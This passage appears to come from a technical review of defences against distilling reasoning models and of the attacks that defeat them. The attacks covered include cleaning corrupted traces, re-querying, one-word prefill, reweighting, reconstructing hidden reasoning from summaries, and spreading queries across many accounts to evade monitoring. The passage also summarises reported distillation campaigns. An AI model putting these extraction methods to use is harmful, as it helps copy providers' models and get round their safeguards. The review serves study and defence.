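Suppose that, at temperature 1, the target assigns 90% probability to a sensible token and 10% to an odd one, and that $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ is −1 for the sensible token and +1 for the odd one. The odd token's probability rises from 10% to 45%. If the sensible token had started at 99%, the odd one would have risen only from 1% to 7%. Most of the distortion from ADS therefore occurs where the target is uncertain.

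The defence also makes the target worse for honest customers, who receive the altered replies too. Libon and colleagues focus on settings where the target still answers at least 70% of GSM8K problems correctly, which is at most 20 points below its normal accuracy. When the target loses the full 20 points, the surrogate's accuracy falls by about 40%, leaving it worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature until the target loses the same 20 points barely harms the surrogate, so ADS does specifically degrade the training signal.

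ADS also makes users wait longer for answers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that it multiplied generation time by 2.9 on GSM8K and by 3.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Cleaning, asking again and prefilling

Libon and colleagues kept the models and data from the original ADS experiments and changed only the attacker. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the surrogate was Llama-3.2-3B. The attacker had 5,231 GSM8K prompts. The researchers tried five strengths of ADS within the usable range.

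ADS visibly damages the output. Stray words appear at the start of a trace or paragraph, and the target sometimes falls into a loop. In one trace, a long run of "xD" follows a correct solution. An attacker can delete repeated characters, lines and short phrases without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. This deletion alone raised the surrogate above its undistilled accuracy at all five strengths.

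More elaborate cleaning helped further. When the attacker deleted repetitions and the tokens that GPT-4o mini identified as noisy, the surrogate lost only about as much accuracy as the target did. Discarding traces with wrong answers made little difference, and deleting words to which the surrogate assigned low probability made things worse.

An attacker whose budget averages one query per prompt must skip one prompt to repeat another that got a wrong answer, and doing so brought no clear gain. A budget of at least two queries per prompt did bring a clear gain, and at the three weakest defence strengths the surrogate almost matched one trained on ordinary samples.

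Libon and colleagues argue that a larger budget is realistic because honest customers also have to ask again when the defence spoils a reply. They estimated how many attempts such a customer would need on average and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, recovery was nearly complete with this budget, although they interpolated that result from other budgets rather than testing it directly. Their estimate of the attempts needed is probably too low because it leaves out prompts that the target failed to solve in 16 attempts.

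Repeating a query helps an attacker only if they can recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K has an answer key, and an attacker can test programs by running them, but essays and legal advice have no such check. Repeated querying therefore probably generalises poorly to open-ended tasks.

Finally, Libon and colleagues let the attacker use response prefill to supply one ordinary opening word. This raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every budget. With the larger budgets, the surrogate nearly recovered its normal accuracy at all five ADS strengths. A plausible opening word makes the target's next-token predictions more confident, and ADS has less effect on confident predictions. Libon and colleagues measured this effect and found that, with prefill, ADS changed the target's most likely token at fewer positions.

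| Change to the attack | Already in place | Effect on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting repetitions | Nothing | Rises above its undistilled accuracy at all five strengths |
| Asking again, same total budget | Deletion | No clear gain |
| At least twice the budget | Deletion, asking again | Near-full recovery at the three weakest strengths |
| One-word prefill | All of the above | About 5 points more; near-full recovery at all five strengths with larger budgets |

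The paper's statement that a one-token prefill "neutralizes" ADS therefore applies to the whole combination. Libon and colleagues didn't test prefill or a larger budget without cleaning, so the effect of either alone is unknown. Prefill did still help an attacker who had already cleaned the traces and asked again. This makes sense because prefill prevents some of the damage before there is a finished trace to clean.

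ADS resisted extraction at much higher strengths. At the strongest setting, extra queries hardly helped the attacker, but the target's accuracy had fallen well below the 70% floor.

### Giving better examples more weight

An attacker can also adapt without asking the target anything more. Allouah and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the provider moves first. The provider turns the original target $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into a defended version, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The attacker then decides how much each reply should count in training, which produces an effective distribution of examples, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the surrogate of training on reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the game is

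$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

where the average is over replies drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The provider has to keep $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ within a set KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or the replies would become useless. The attacker has to keep $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ within a set divergence of $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, because reweighting can't create replies that the target never gave. A passive attacker has a limit of zero and counts every reply equally.

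If one side's choice is fixed, the other's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

As a reply's value rises, the attacker gives it exponentially more weight, while the provider makes it exponentially rarer. In the experiments, the attacker estimated a reply's value by checking whether training on it would reduce the surrogate's loss on held-out problems. With $\eta = 0.5$, as in these experiments, a reply valued 2 units higher than another counted about 2.7 times as much.

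This value is the ADS score with the sign reversed. The provider must estimate it on a proxy, while the attacker can calculate it on the surrogate itself during training. The attacker therefore has better information about which replies are useful, though only the provider controls which replies are generated.

Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, product of experts (PoE). It treats a reply as valuable if the target finds it much more likely than the proxy does. The provider's best response then becomes a blend of the two models:

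$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\lambda}$$

PoE steers the target towards text that the weaker model might also have produced. An automated judge rated PoE's traces as easier to check than those from ADS.

The table shows the results with the same target, proxy and surrogate models that Libon and colleagues used.

| Problems and defence | Target's accuracy | Passive surrogate | Reweighting surrogate | Generation time |
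|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1% | about 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | about 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On both sets of problems, reweighting restored about three-quarters of the accuracy that the passive surrogate lost to ADS. For PoE, it restored roughly 60%. The MATH results varied more between training runs but showed the same pattern. Reweighting needs held-out problems with known answers, which the passive attacker didn't use. Access to these problems doesn't seem to explain the gain, because reweighting didn't help when the target was undefended.

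Simple filtering helped less than reweighting. Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained an unexpected script or a long run of one token, and the passive surrogate gained only 2.6 points against ADS and 5.5 against PoE. Reweighting the unfiltered traces did better than filtering by 15.7 and 12.7 points. Libon and colleagues had gained much more from removing repetitions, perhaps because they cut only the repeated passages, whereas filtering also discards the useful parts of a trace.

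Neither group combined reweighting with cleaning, repeated queries and prefill. The gains would probably overlap, since one of Allouah and colleagues' examples of a low-value trace repeats the same word over and over.

### What a naive attacker can show

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine configurations of simpler defences. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the surrogate was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already capable model from the same family. The attacker sent each of 10,000 prompts once and trained the surrogate on the uncleaned replies.

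The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The first three score columns are for the surrogate, and the last is for the target with the defence applied.

| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) | Target's mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing every reply | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Wrong answers in 30% of replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
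| Cutting replies at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Jiang describes the naive attacker as giving a lower bound on a defence's effectiveness in one passage and an upper bound in another. The upper bound is correct, because a more capable attacker can always fall back on the naive method, so a defence can't work better against them than it does against the naive attacker. Paraphrasing failed against the naive attacker, so it would also fail against stronger ones, at least for these models. Removing the reasoning succeeded, but it might not stop a stronger attacker, who could use the final answers to train the surrogate to work out its own reasoning.

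That success may also be partly an artefact. In Jiang's design, the target writes a full solution and the provider then strips out the reasoning, which should leave the final answer as accurate as before. But the target's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the stripping often removed or damaged the answer too, in which case the surrogate learned partly from broken replies.

The failures also call for caution because the results table does not give the surrogate's score before distillation. If the surrogate could already program well, it may have had little to learn from the target, and a flat programming score would then not be evidence about the defence. Small differences are also weak evidence, since the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% in programming is four problems.

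Other evidence suggests that training on worked reasoning improves a surrogate. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K when the training data included those models' reasoning, but 3.4% when the data contained only questions and answers. It scored only 0.8% before training, so some of the gain may have come from learning to present an answer in the required form.

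A defence that rewrites reasoning traces can also, in effect, remove the reasoning. Ma and colleagues (2026) defended a target by having a model rewrite its traces, and reported that the surrogate's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the target's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten traces that Ma's group had released and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. The target's accuracy is based only on final answers, so it doesn't reflect the loss of the explanation to customers.

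### Deleting the sentences that guide the reasoning

ADS is easy to undo partly because the damage is easy to see. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should also be hard to detect. They propose TARS, a method that deletes a few well-chosen sentences from each trace.

It relies on earlier work by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that certain sentences in a trace, which they call thought anchors, disproportionately influence what the model writes afterwards. The provider looks for these sentences using the target's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Some heads repeatedly draw on the same few sentences, so the provider scores each sentence by how much attention later parts of the trace give it through those heads.

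TARS then deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks. Within each group, it deletes the highest-scoring sentences first. It keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer. The target has already finished its reply, so its accuracy can't change. The provider needs one extra pass through the target for each trace, but no proxy.

Hartman and colleagues found that TARS lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B on MATH, and that deleting more sentences generally lowered it further. It had no meaningful effect on Llama 3.2 1B, which did badly on MATH even with intact traces. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the appendix reports no drop in accuracy for any of the three surrogates, although the abstract lists this benchmark among the successes.

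The claim that TARS is hard to detect holds better for light use than heavy use. The table shows two signs an attacker could check on MATH without seeing the original trace: perplexity relative to clean text, and a language model's rating of how well the trace reads.

| Defence | Relative perplexity | Rating (out of 5) | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.62 | 54.7% |
| ADS, weakest setting | 1.02 | 4.44 | 53.8% |
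| ADS, strongest setting | 1.02 | 2.97 | 40.2% |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences | 1.24 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
| TARS, up to 30 sentences | 2.75 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

TARS is easier to spot than ADS by perplexity, but perplexity makes ADS look better than it is because repeated text is easy to predict. TARS does better on measures that compare the altered trace with the original, but an attacker never sees the original. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, deleting up to 30 sentences lowered the rating to 1.06.

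Hartman and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends each query four times and keeps the longest reply, assuming it has lost the fewest sentences. They report that TARS largely withstood this attack and that the surrogate sometimes did even worse, while ADS became less effective. A harder test would be an attacker who uses another model to fill in the missing steps.

### Changing the style for suspected attackers

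Gudibande and colleagues found that surrogates readily copy a target's style. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, try to exploit this by giving suspected attackers correct answers in an unhelpful style, while other customers receive the normal text.

They use four styles. One thinks aloud in informal notes, one wanders into an irrelevant problem, one starts down a wrong path and then corrects itself, and one is full of jargon. For each style, they collect normal and styled replies to the same prompts and average the difference between the target's hidden states. This gives a direction $\hat{v}$, scaled to length 1, which the provider adds to the hidden state $x_t$ at one layer as the target writes:

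$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\, \|x_t\|\, \hat{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and multiplying by the length of $x_t$ keeps the push in proportion to the hidden state. The style changes unpredictably from request to request, so the attacker can't learn one fixed pattern and remove it.

With Gemma 3 12B as the target, the surrogates lost between 6% and 12% of their accuracy on mathematics and much less on multiple-choice questions. The defence causes modest losses compared with those ADS causes in a passive surrogate, but it adds very little delay and leaves honest customers' replies unchanged.

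The defence depends on a way of identifying attackers, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but don't build. When they altered half of the training replies, the surrogate did about as well as with none altered. Its performance dropped markedly when they altered 75%, so the provider would have to detect most of an attacker's requests.

They tested two ways of cleaning the text. One was DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that changes words and reorders sentences. It didn't restore the surrogate's accuracy, which fits Jiang's finding that paraphrasing by the provider didn't hinder distillation. In both cases, paraphrasing changed the wording but kept the structure of the solution, whether that structure was helpful or harmful.

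Rewriting the traces with a general language model worked. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no information about the four styles, removed the digressions and put the traces into plain prose, and surrogates then learned from them easily. Traces in the three wordiest styles became especially useful, perhaps because the originals contained more detail. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that an attacker willing to pay for a capable rewriting model can largely defeat the defence.

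However, the rewriting model was larger than the 12-billion-parameter target. The rewriter may have used its own mathematical ability to repair the reasoning, and an attacker who had such a model could have distilled from it directly. Someone copying a leading commercial model would have to use a rewriter weaker than the target, and this experiment doesn't show how well that would work. Libon and colleagues' cleaning results are better evidence that such an attacker could succeed, because they came from deleting text, which adds no knowledge.

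### Surrogates unlike the proxy

A defence tuned on a proxy is useful only if it also harms the model that the attacker trains. ADS passes a basic version of this test, since it was tuned on a Qwen proxy and still greatly reduced the performance of a passive Llama surrogate. But both models had about 3 billion parameters, and neither Libon's nor Allouah's group tried a much larger surrogate.

Allouah and colleagues tried a smaller proxy, replacing Qwen2.5-3B with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With its strength unchanged, ADS cut the target's accuracy on GSM8K to 21%. After they retuned it to restore the target to 82%, the passive surrogate reached 40%, compared with 34% under the original proxy. The reweighting surrogate reached 52% with either proxy. The choice of proxy therefore affected how strong ADS looked against a passive attacker but made almost no difference against one who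 reweighted. PoE was less sensitive to the change, leaving the target at 78% without retuning.

TARS and the style defence don't rely on a proxy that could differ from the attacker's surrogate, but their effects still depend on the surrogate. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's experiments, digressions alone cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K by up to 32%. Llama-3.1-8B followed a different pattern from the other models, and on MATH the informal notes harmed it most. Qwen3-8B, a strong surrogate, lost only 6% to 7% when the provider mixed all four styles. If stronger surrogates generally lose less, the defence would be least effective against the best-equipped attackers, but four models are too few to establish whether they do. The largest surrogate in any of these experiments had only 8 billion parameters.

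## Combining reconstructed reasoning with reinforcement learning

Most tests of distillation defences stop once the surrogate has trained on the target's replies. Developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the correct attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capable attacker would do the same, and that a defence which looks strong after distillation may then fail. The paper focuses mainly on a defence that the large providers already use, returning a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace.

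### What a summary removes

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for returning summaries, written by a different model, instead of Claude's raw reasoning. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of that month lists the summaries as a defence against distillation, and counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and gains a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology.

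Suppose a model has to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. In its trace, it might work out the remainders for the first four powers of 7 (2, 4, 3 and 1), find that they repeat every four steps, and conclude that the answer is 1. A summary might read "find the repeating pattern and apply it". A surrogate trained on the trace practises small steps that each follow from the one before, while a surrogate trained on the summary has to get from the question to the answer without having seen those steps.

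### Writing the missing steps

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, train a model to reconstruct the reasoning that the target's summaries leave out. (This is a different Zhang from the one who worked with Morris and Shmatikov on recovering hidden prompts.) The attacker starts with a helper, an open reasoning model whose traces anyone can read, and summarises those traces in the style of the target's summaries. The attacker then trains an inverter, much as in prompt recovery, to write the helper's trace from the question, the summary and the answer. Finally, the attacker gives the inverter the target's summaries and answers, with the questions, and trains the surrogate on the traces it writes. These traces only need to be useful for training, so they may differ from the target's own reasoning.

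The targets were DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose real traces allow a comparison, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces. The weak helper was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The surrogates were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on about 10,000 questions. The table shows their accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), science and mathematics problems (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

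| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | Code, Qwen | Code, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| Weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| R1: answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| R1: reconstructed, weak helper | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% | 30.9% | 8.8% |
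| R1: real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers only | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: reconstructed, weak helper | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: reconstructed, R1 as helper | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 10.0% |

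Reconstructed traces were nearly always better training text than answers alone, but part of their advantage comes from the alternatives making models worse. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries cut Qwen's score on MATH500 from 71.2% to 19.8%. Training on traces reconstructed with the weak helper instead brought Qwen to 73.2%, only two points above its original score. On programming, Llama got worse with every kind of training text, including R1's real traces.

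The two rows that look best for GPT-5.4 mini should also be compared with training on R1's own traces. An attacker who uses R1 as the helper already has those traces, and training on them directly did better than training on the reconstructed ones in three of the six columns and worse in two. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini score about the same on these benchmarks, so the attacker had little to gain from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can read. The weak-helper results also suggest this, since reconstruction beat the helper's own traces in five of six columns. But the inverter was a 7-billion-parameter model, so some of that gain may come from the inverter rather than the target.

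Withholding the summary as well didn't stop the attack. When R1 was the helper and the attack used only GPT-5.4 mini's answers, the surrogates scored 0.3 to 5.2 points lower than with summaries. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.

### Why distillation comes before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues train on the reconstructed traces but do not follow this with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could make a model solve a problem more often, or let it solve problems it never could before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, distinguish these effects using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

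Suppose a surrogate solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning samples eight attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is only 0.8%, so there is almost never a correct attempt to reinforce. If distillation first raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%.

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more accurate on a single attempt but often narrowed the range of problems they could solve given many attempts, whereas distillation could widen it. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of them than it did after reinforcement learning.

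Javaheri and colleagues give a theoretical reason, which depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Averaged over the target's possible replies, distillation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the target's and surrogate's probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

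where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. Imagine a problem with two correct solutions, each of which the target gives half the time. The distillation loss becomes infinite if the surrogate gives either solution zero probability, so the surrogate has to spread its guesses, and some may land on wrong answers. Under reinforcement learning, a surrogate that always gives the same correct solution pays only a small penalty, while wrong answers become very costly as $\beta$ shrinks.

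Researchers still disagree about how firm this division of labour is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended a model's range. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) accepts that distillation extends it, but attributes this to new knowledge rather than new reasoning patterns. If so, hiding a model's reasoning offers little protection as long as its answers and summaries still convey facts and methods that the surrogate lacks.

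### Either stage alone, and both together

Javaheri and colleagues trained small base models on the same questions with each method alone and with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, or 1.5 billion for the smallest student. The table shows accuracy averaged over GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

| Model | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
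|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning gave the best result for every model. The right baseline for an attack is reinforcement learning alone, because it needs nothing from the target. Against that baseline, distillation added 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma and at most 1.3 for the Qwen models. The finished Qwen2.5-1.5B surrogate scored 30.6 points higher than the untrained model, but the target's outputs account for only half a point of that gain.

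It is less certain whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation on a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. Javaheri and colleagues saw this only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which habitually writes Python code and then makes up the output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit, while distillation removed it. Their tests limited every reply to 2,048 tokens, which could penalise a surrogate that had learned to reason at length. When they replaced the usual teacher for Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-14B, the distilled model's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, perhaps partly because replies were truncated.

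Both stages are worth testing regardless of that ranking. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes how developers already collect traces from a trained model and use them to give the original model a better starting point for another round of reinforcement learning. An attacker could use a closed model's traces instead.

### Antidistillation sampling, before and after

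Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether antidistillation sampling (ADS) still works once the attacker adds reinforcement learning (RL). ADS steers the target towards tokens that harm a surrogate's training. They set the strength of ADS by how much accuracy the target lost relative to its normal level. The table gives the surrogates' average scores on the same three benchmarks.

| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
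|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, target loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, target loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, target loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

The claim that ADS fails is based on the Qwen columns. Before reinforcement learning, the middle setting lowered the surrogate's score by 7.3 points. After reinforcement learning, that difference was gone, and only the most extreme setting, which also ruined the target's performance, still lowered it.

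But reinforcement learning alone took the Qwen model to 40.3%, and undefended distillation added only 0.3 points to that, so there was almost no benefit for a defence to remove. On Minerva Math alone, distillation did add about 2.5 points, and the two weaker settings of ADS left that gain intact, which gives the result some support. Qwen2.5 was still a poor choice for this test, because in later experiments Javaheri and colleagues found that these models reached the same performance whether they had trained on full traces, reconstructed traces or none.

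On Llama, where distillation helped more, the outcome was nearly the reverse. The weaker setting of ADS lowered the surrogate's score by 1.4 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.6 points after it. Both defended surrogates finished below the one that had skipped distillation, but that comparison may not be fair. The undistilled surrogate's scores are identical to those of a model trained on easier problems in another experiment, although the paper describes a harder set for this one.

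Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that ADS can sometimes work. They suggest that the Llama surrogates had a worse teacher, and point out that a provider would be unlikely to accept a 10% loss of accuracy in its own product. That is a good argument against deploying ADS, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning undoes its effect. The attackers here also trained on the altered text without cleaning it. Libon and colleagues had recovered most of the lost accuracy by deleting repetitions and asking again, but nobody has yet tested that kind of cleaning with reinforcement learning.

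### From a Qwen teacher to a Llama surrogate

Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed reasoning from summaries more simply than Zhang's group did. They gave the summaries to an expander, a weak, general-purpose Llama model with no special training, which wrote out full solutions. Their first test used an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, so that they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. The surrogate was Llama-3.2-3B.

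| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Reconstructed traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of both stages | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
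| Reconstructed traces, second round of both stages | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After distillation, full traces gave better results than summaries on all three benchmarks, but reinforcement learning closed the gap on the two harder ones. Testing only after distillation would therefore have suggested that summaries offer some protection on those two benchmarks. Both surrogates also beat reinforcement learning alone there by about 5 to 6 points, although the two benchmarks draw on the same collection of problems, so they aren't independent confirmation. This is much better evidence than the Qwen test of ADS, because here the target's outputs clearly improved the surrogates.

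The finding of "essentially no gap" excludes GSM8K, where the surrogate trained on reconstructed traces was 12 points behind and scored lower than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues excluded this benchmark because attackers are more likely to care about hard problems. A second round of training on harder questions closed the GSM8K gap but opened a gap of about two points on the other benchmarks. Some of what the summaries left out may therefore matter more as training continues.

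The attack needed both the teacher's summaries and their expansion to retain a benefit after reinforcement learning. When the expander wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, distilling on those solutions added nothing after reinforcement learning, so the useful information came from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries helped at first, but the gain was gone after reinforcement learning.

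### Claude, GPT-5 mini and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, again training Llama-3.2-3B. For comparison, they obtained full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a vulnerability Panfilov and colleagues had reported. More than 99% of those traces matched the length the provider had recorded. Google had already fixed the problem in Gemini, so they could not make this comparison for that model.

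The surrogate averaged 29.1% for Claude and 28.8% for GPT-5 mini when trained on full traces and then with reinforcement learning, compared with 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Reconstructed traces performed similarly to full ones on the harder problems, but on GSM8K they did somewhat worse for GPT-5 mini and better for Claude.

The closed models' outputs thus added about 4.5 to 5 points, but an attacker could have gained at least as much from the open Qwen teacher, whose traces brought the same surrogate to 30.5%. A 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to benefit from whatever Claude does better. If so, the experiment shows that summaries leak useful reasoning, but not that they leak what makes the target valuable.

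The hidden reasoning was also very short. At the setting used in the main comparison, Claude's traces had a median length of 175 tokens, while the R1 traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiments averaged over 6,000. Anthropic notes that summaries from Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models begin with a few lines of more detailed reasoning, which could cover much of a trace that short. In one example, GPT-5 mini's visible answer already contained the whole calculation. Summaries of a long proof or a day's programming would have to leave out far more, and later Claude models may summarise from the first line, as Mythos Preview does.

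### Where the method should carry over

Reinforcement learning of this kind, like repeated querying, works only where the attacker can check the answers. Javaheri and colleagues trained only on mathematics, though they expect similar results for long programming tasks in which a model uses tools and reports its progress. Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction work gave poor results on programming, which is a reason for caution, although they didn't follow distillation with reinforcement learning.

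All the surrogates trained in both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. They argue that the same order of training should work for larger surrogates, since developers of much larger models already use it. It is less clear whether the target's contribution would grow with surrogate size, because a stronger surrogate can make better use of a good trace but also gets further with reinforcement learning alone.

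Unfaithful traces matter little for training a surrogate, which can learn from a reconstructed trace that reaches the right answer by a valid route even if the target reasoned differently. They would matter if the goal were fidelity, such as studying the target's characteristic mistakes, because the invented steps reflect the expander's tendencies.

### Looking at many requests together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any broad defence applied to single replies can succeed. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker who wants to train on it, so removing them harms both. The researchers make an exception for requests in narrow fields where the benefits of refusing outweigh the harm, such as the cybersecurity requests that Anthropic blocks in Claude Fable 5.

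One recommended defence is batch-level monitoring, which examines groups of related requests. The purpose of a single request for a worked solution is unclear, but 10,000 requests that systematically cover a mathematics syllabus might reveal an extraction attempt. The same monitoring could catch attackers who use a closed model to grade their surrogate's attempts during reinforcement learning, or who send it thousands of slightly different prompts to find one that gets past its safeguards.

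The paper suggests this defence as a direction for research but neither designs nor tests it. Providers seem to identify these campaigns mostly after the fact, and an attacker who divides 10,000 questions among 100 accounts sends only 100 from each. A working system would have to link the accounts before the attacker had collected enough data to train on. The detector that JudgeStealer narrowly evaded had a simpler task because it only had to classify one user's queries.

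## What reported distillation campaigns show

Since February 2026, American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese competitors of distilling leading models on a scale far beyond any published experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach it. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have stood out by volume.

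In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What it reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
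| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, hacking skills, grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Improved versions of its own users' sessions, grading of answers |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | Transcripts bought from data vendors |

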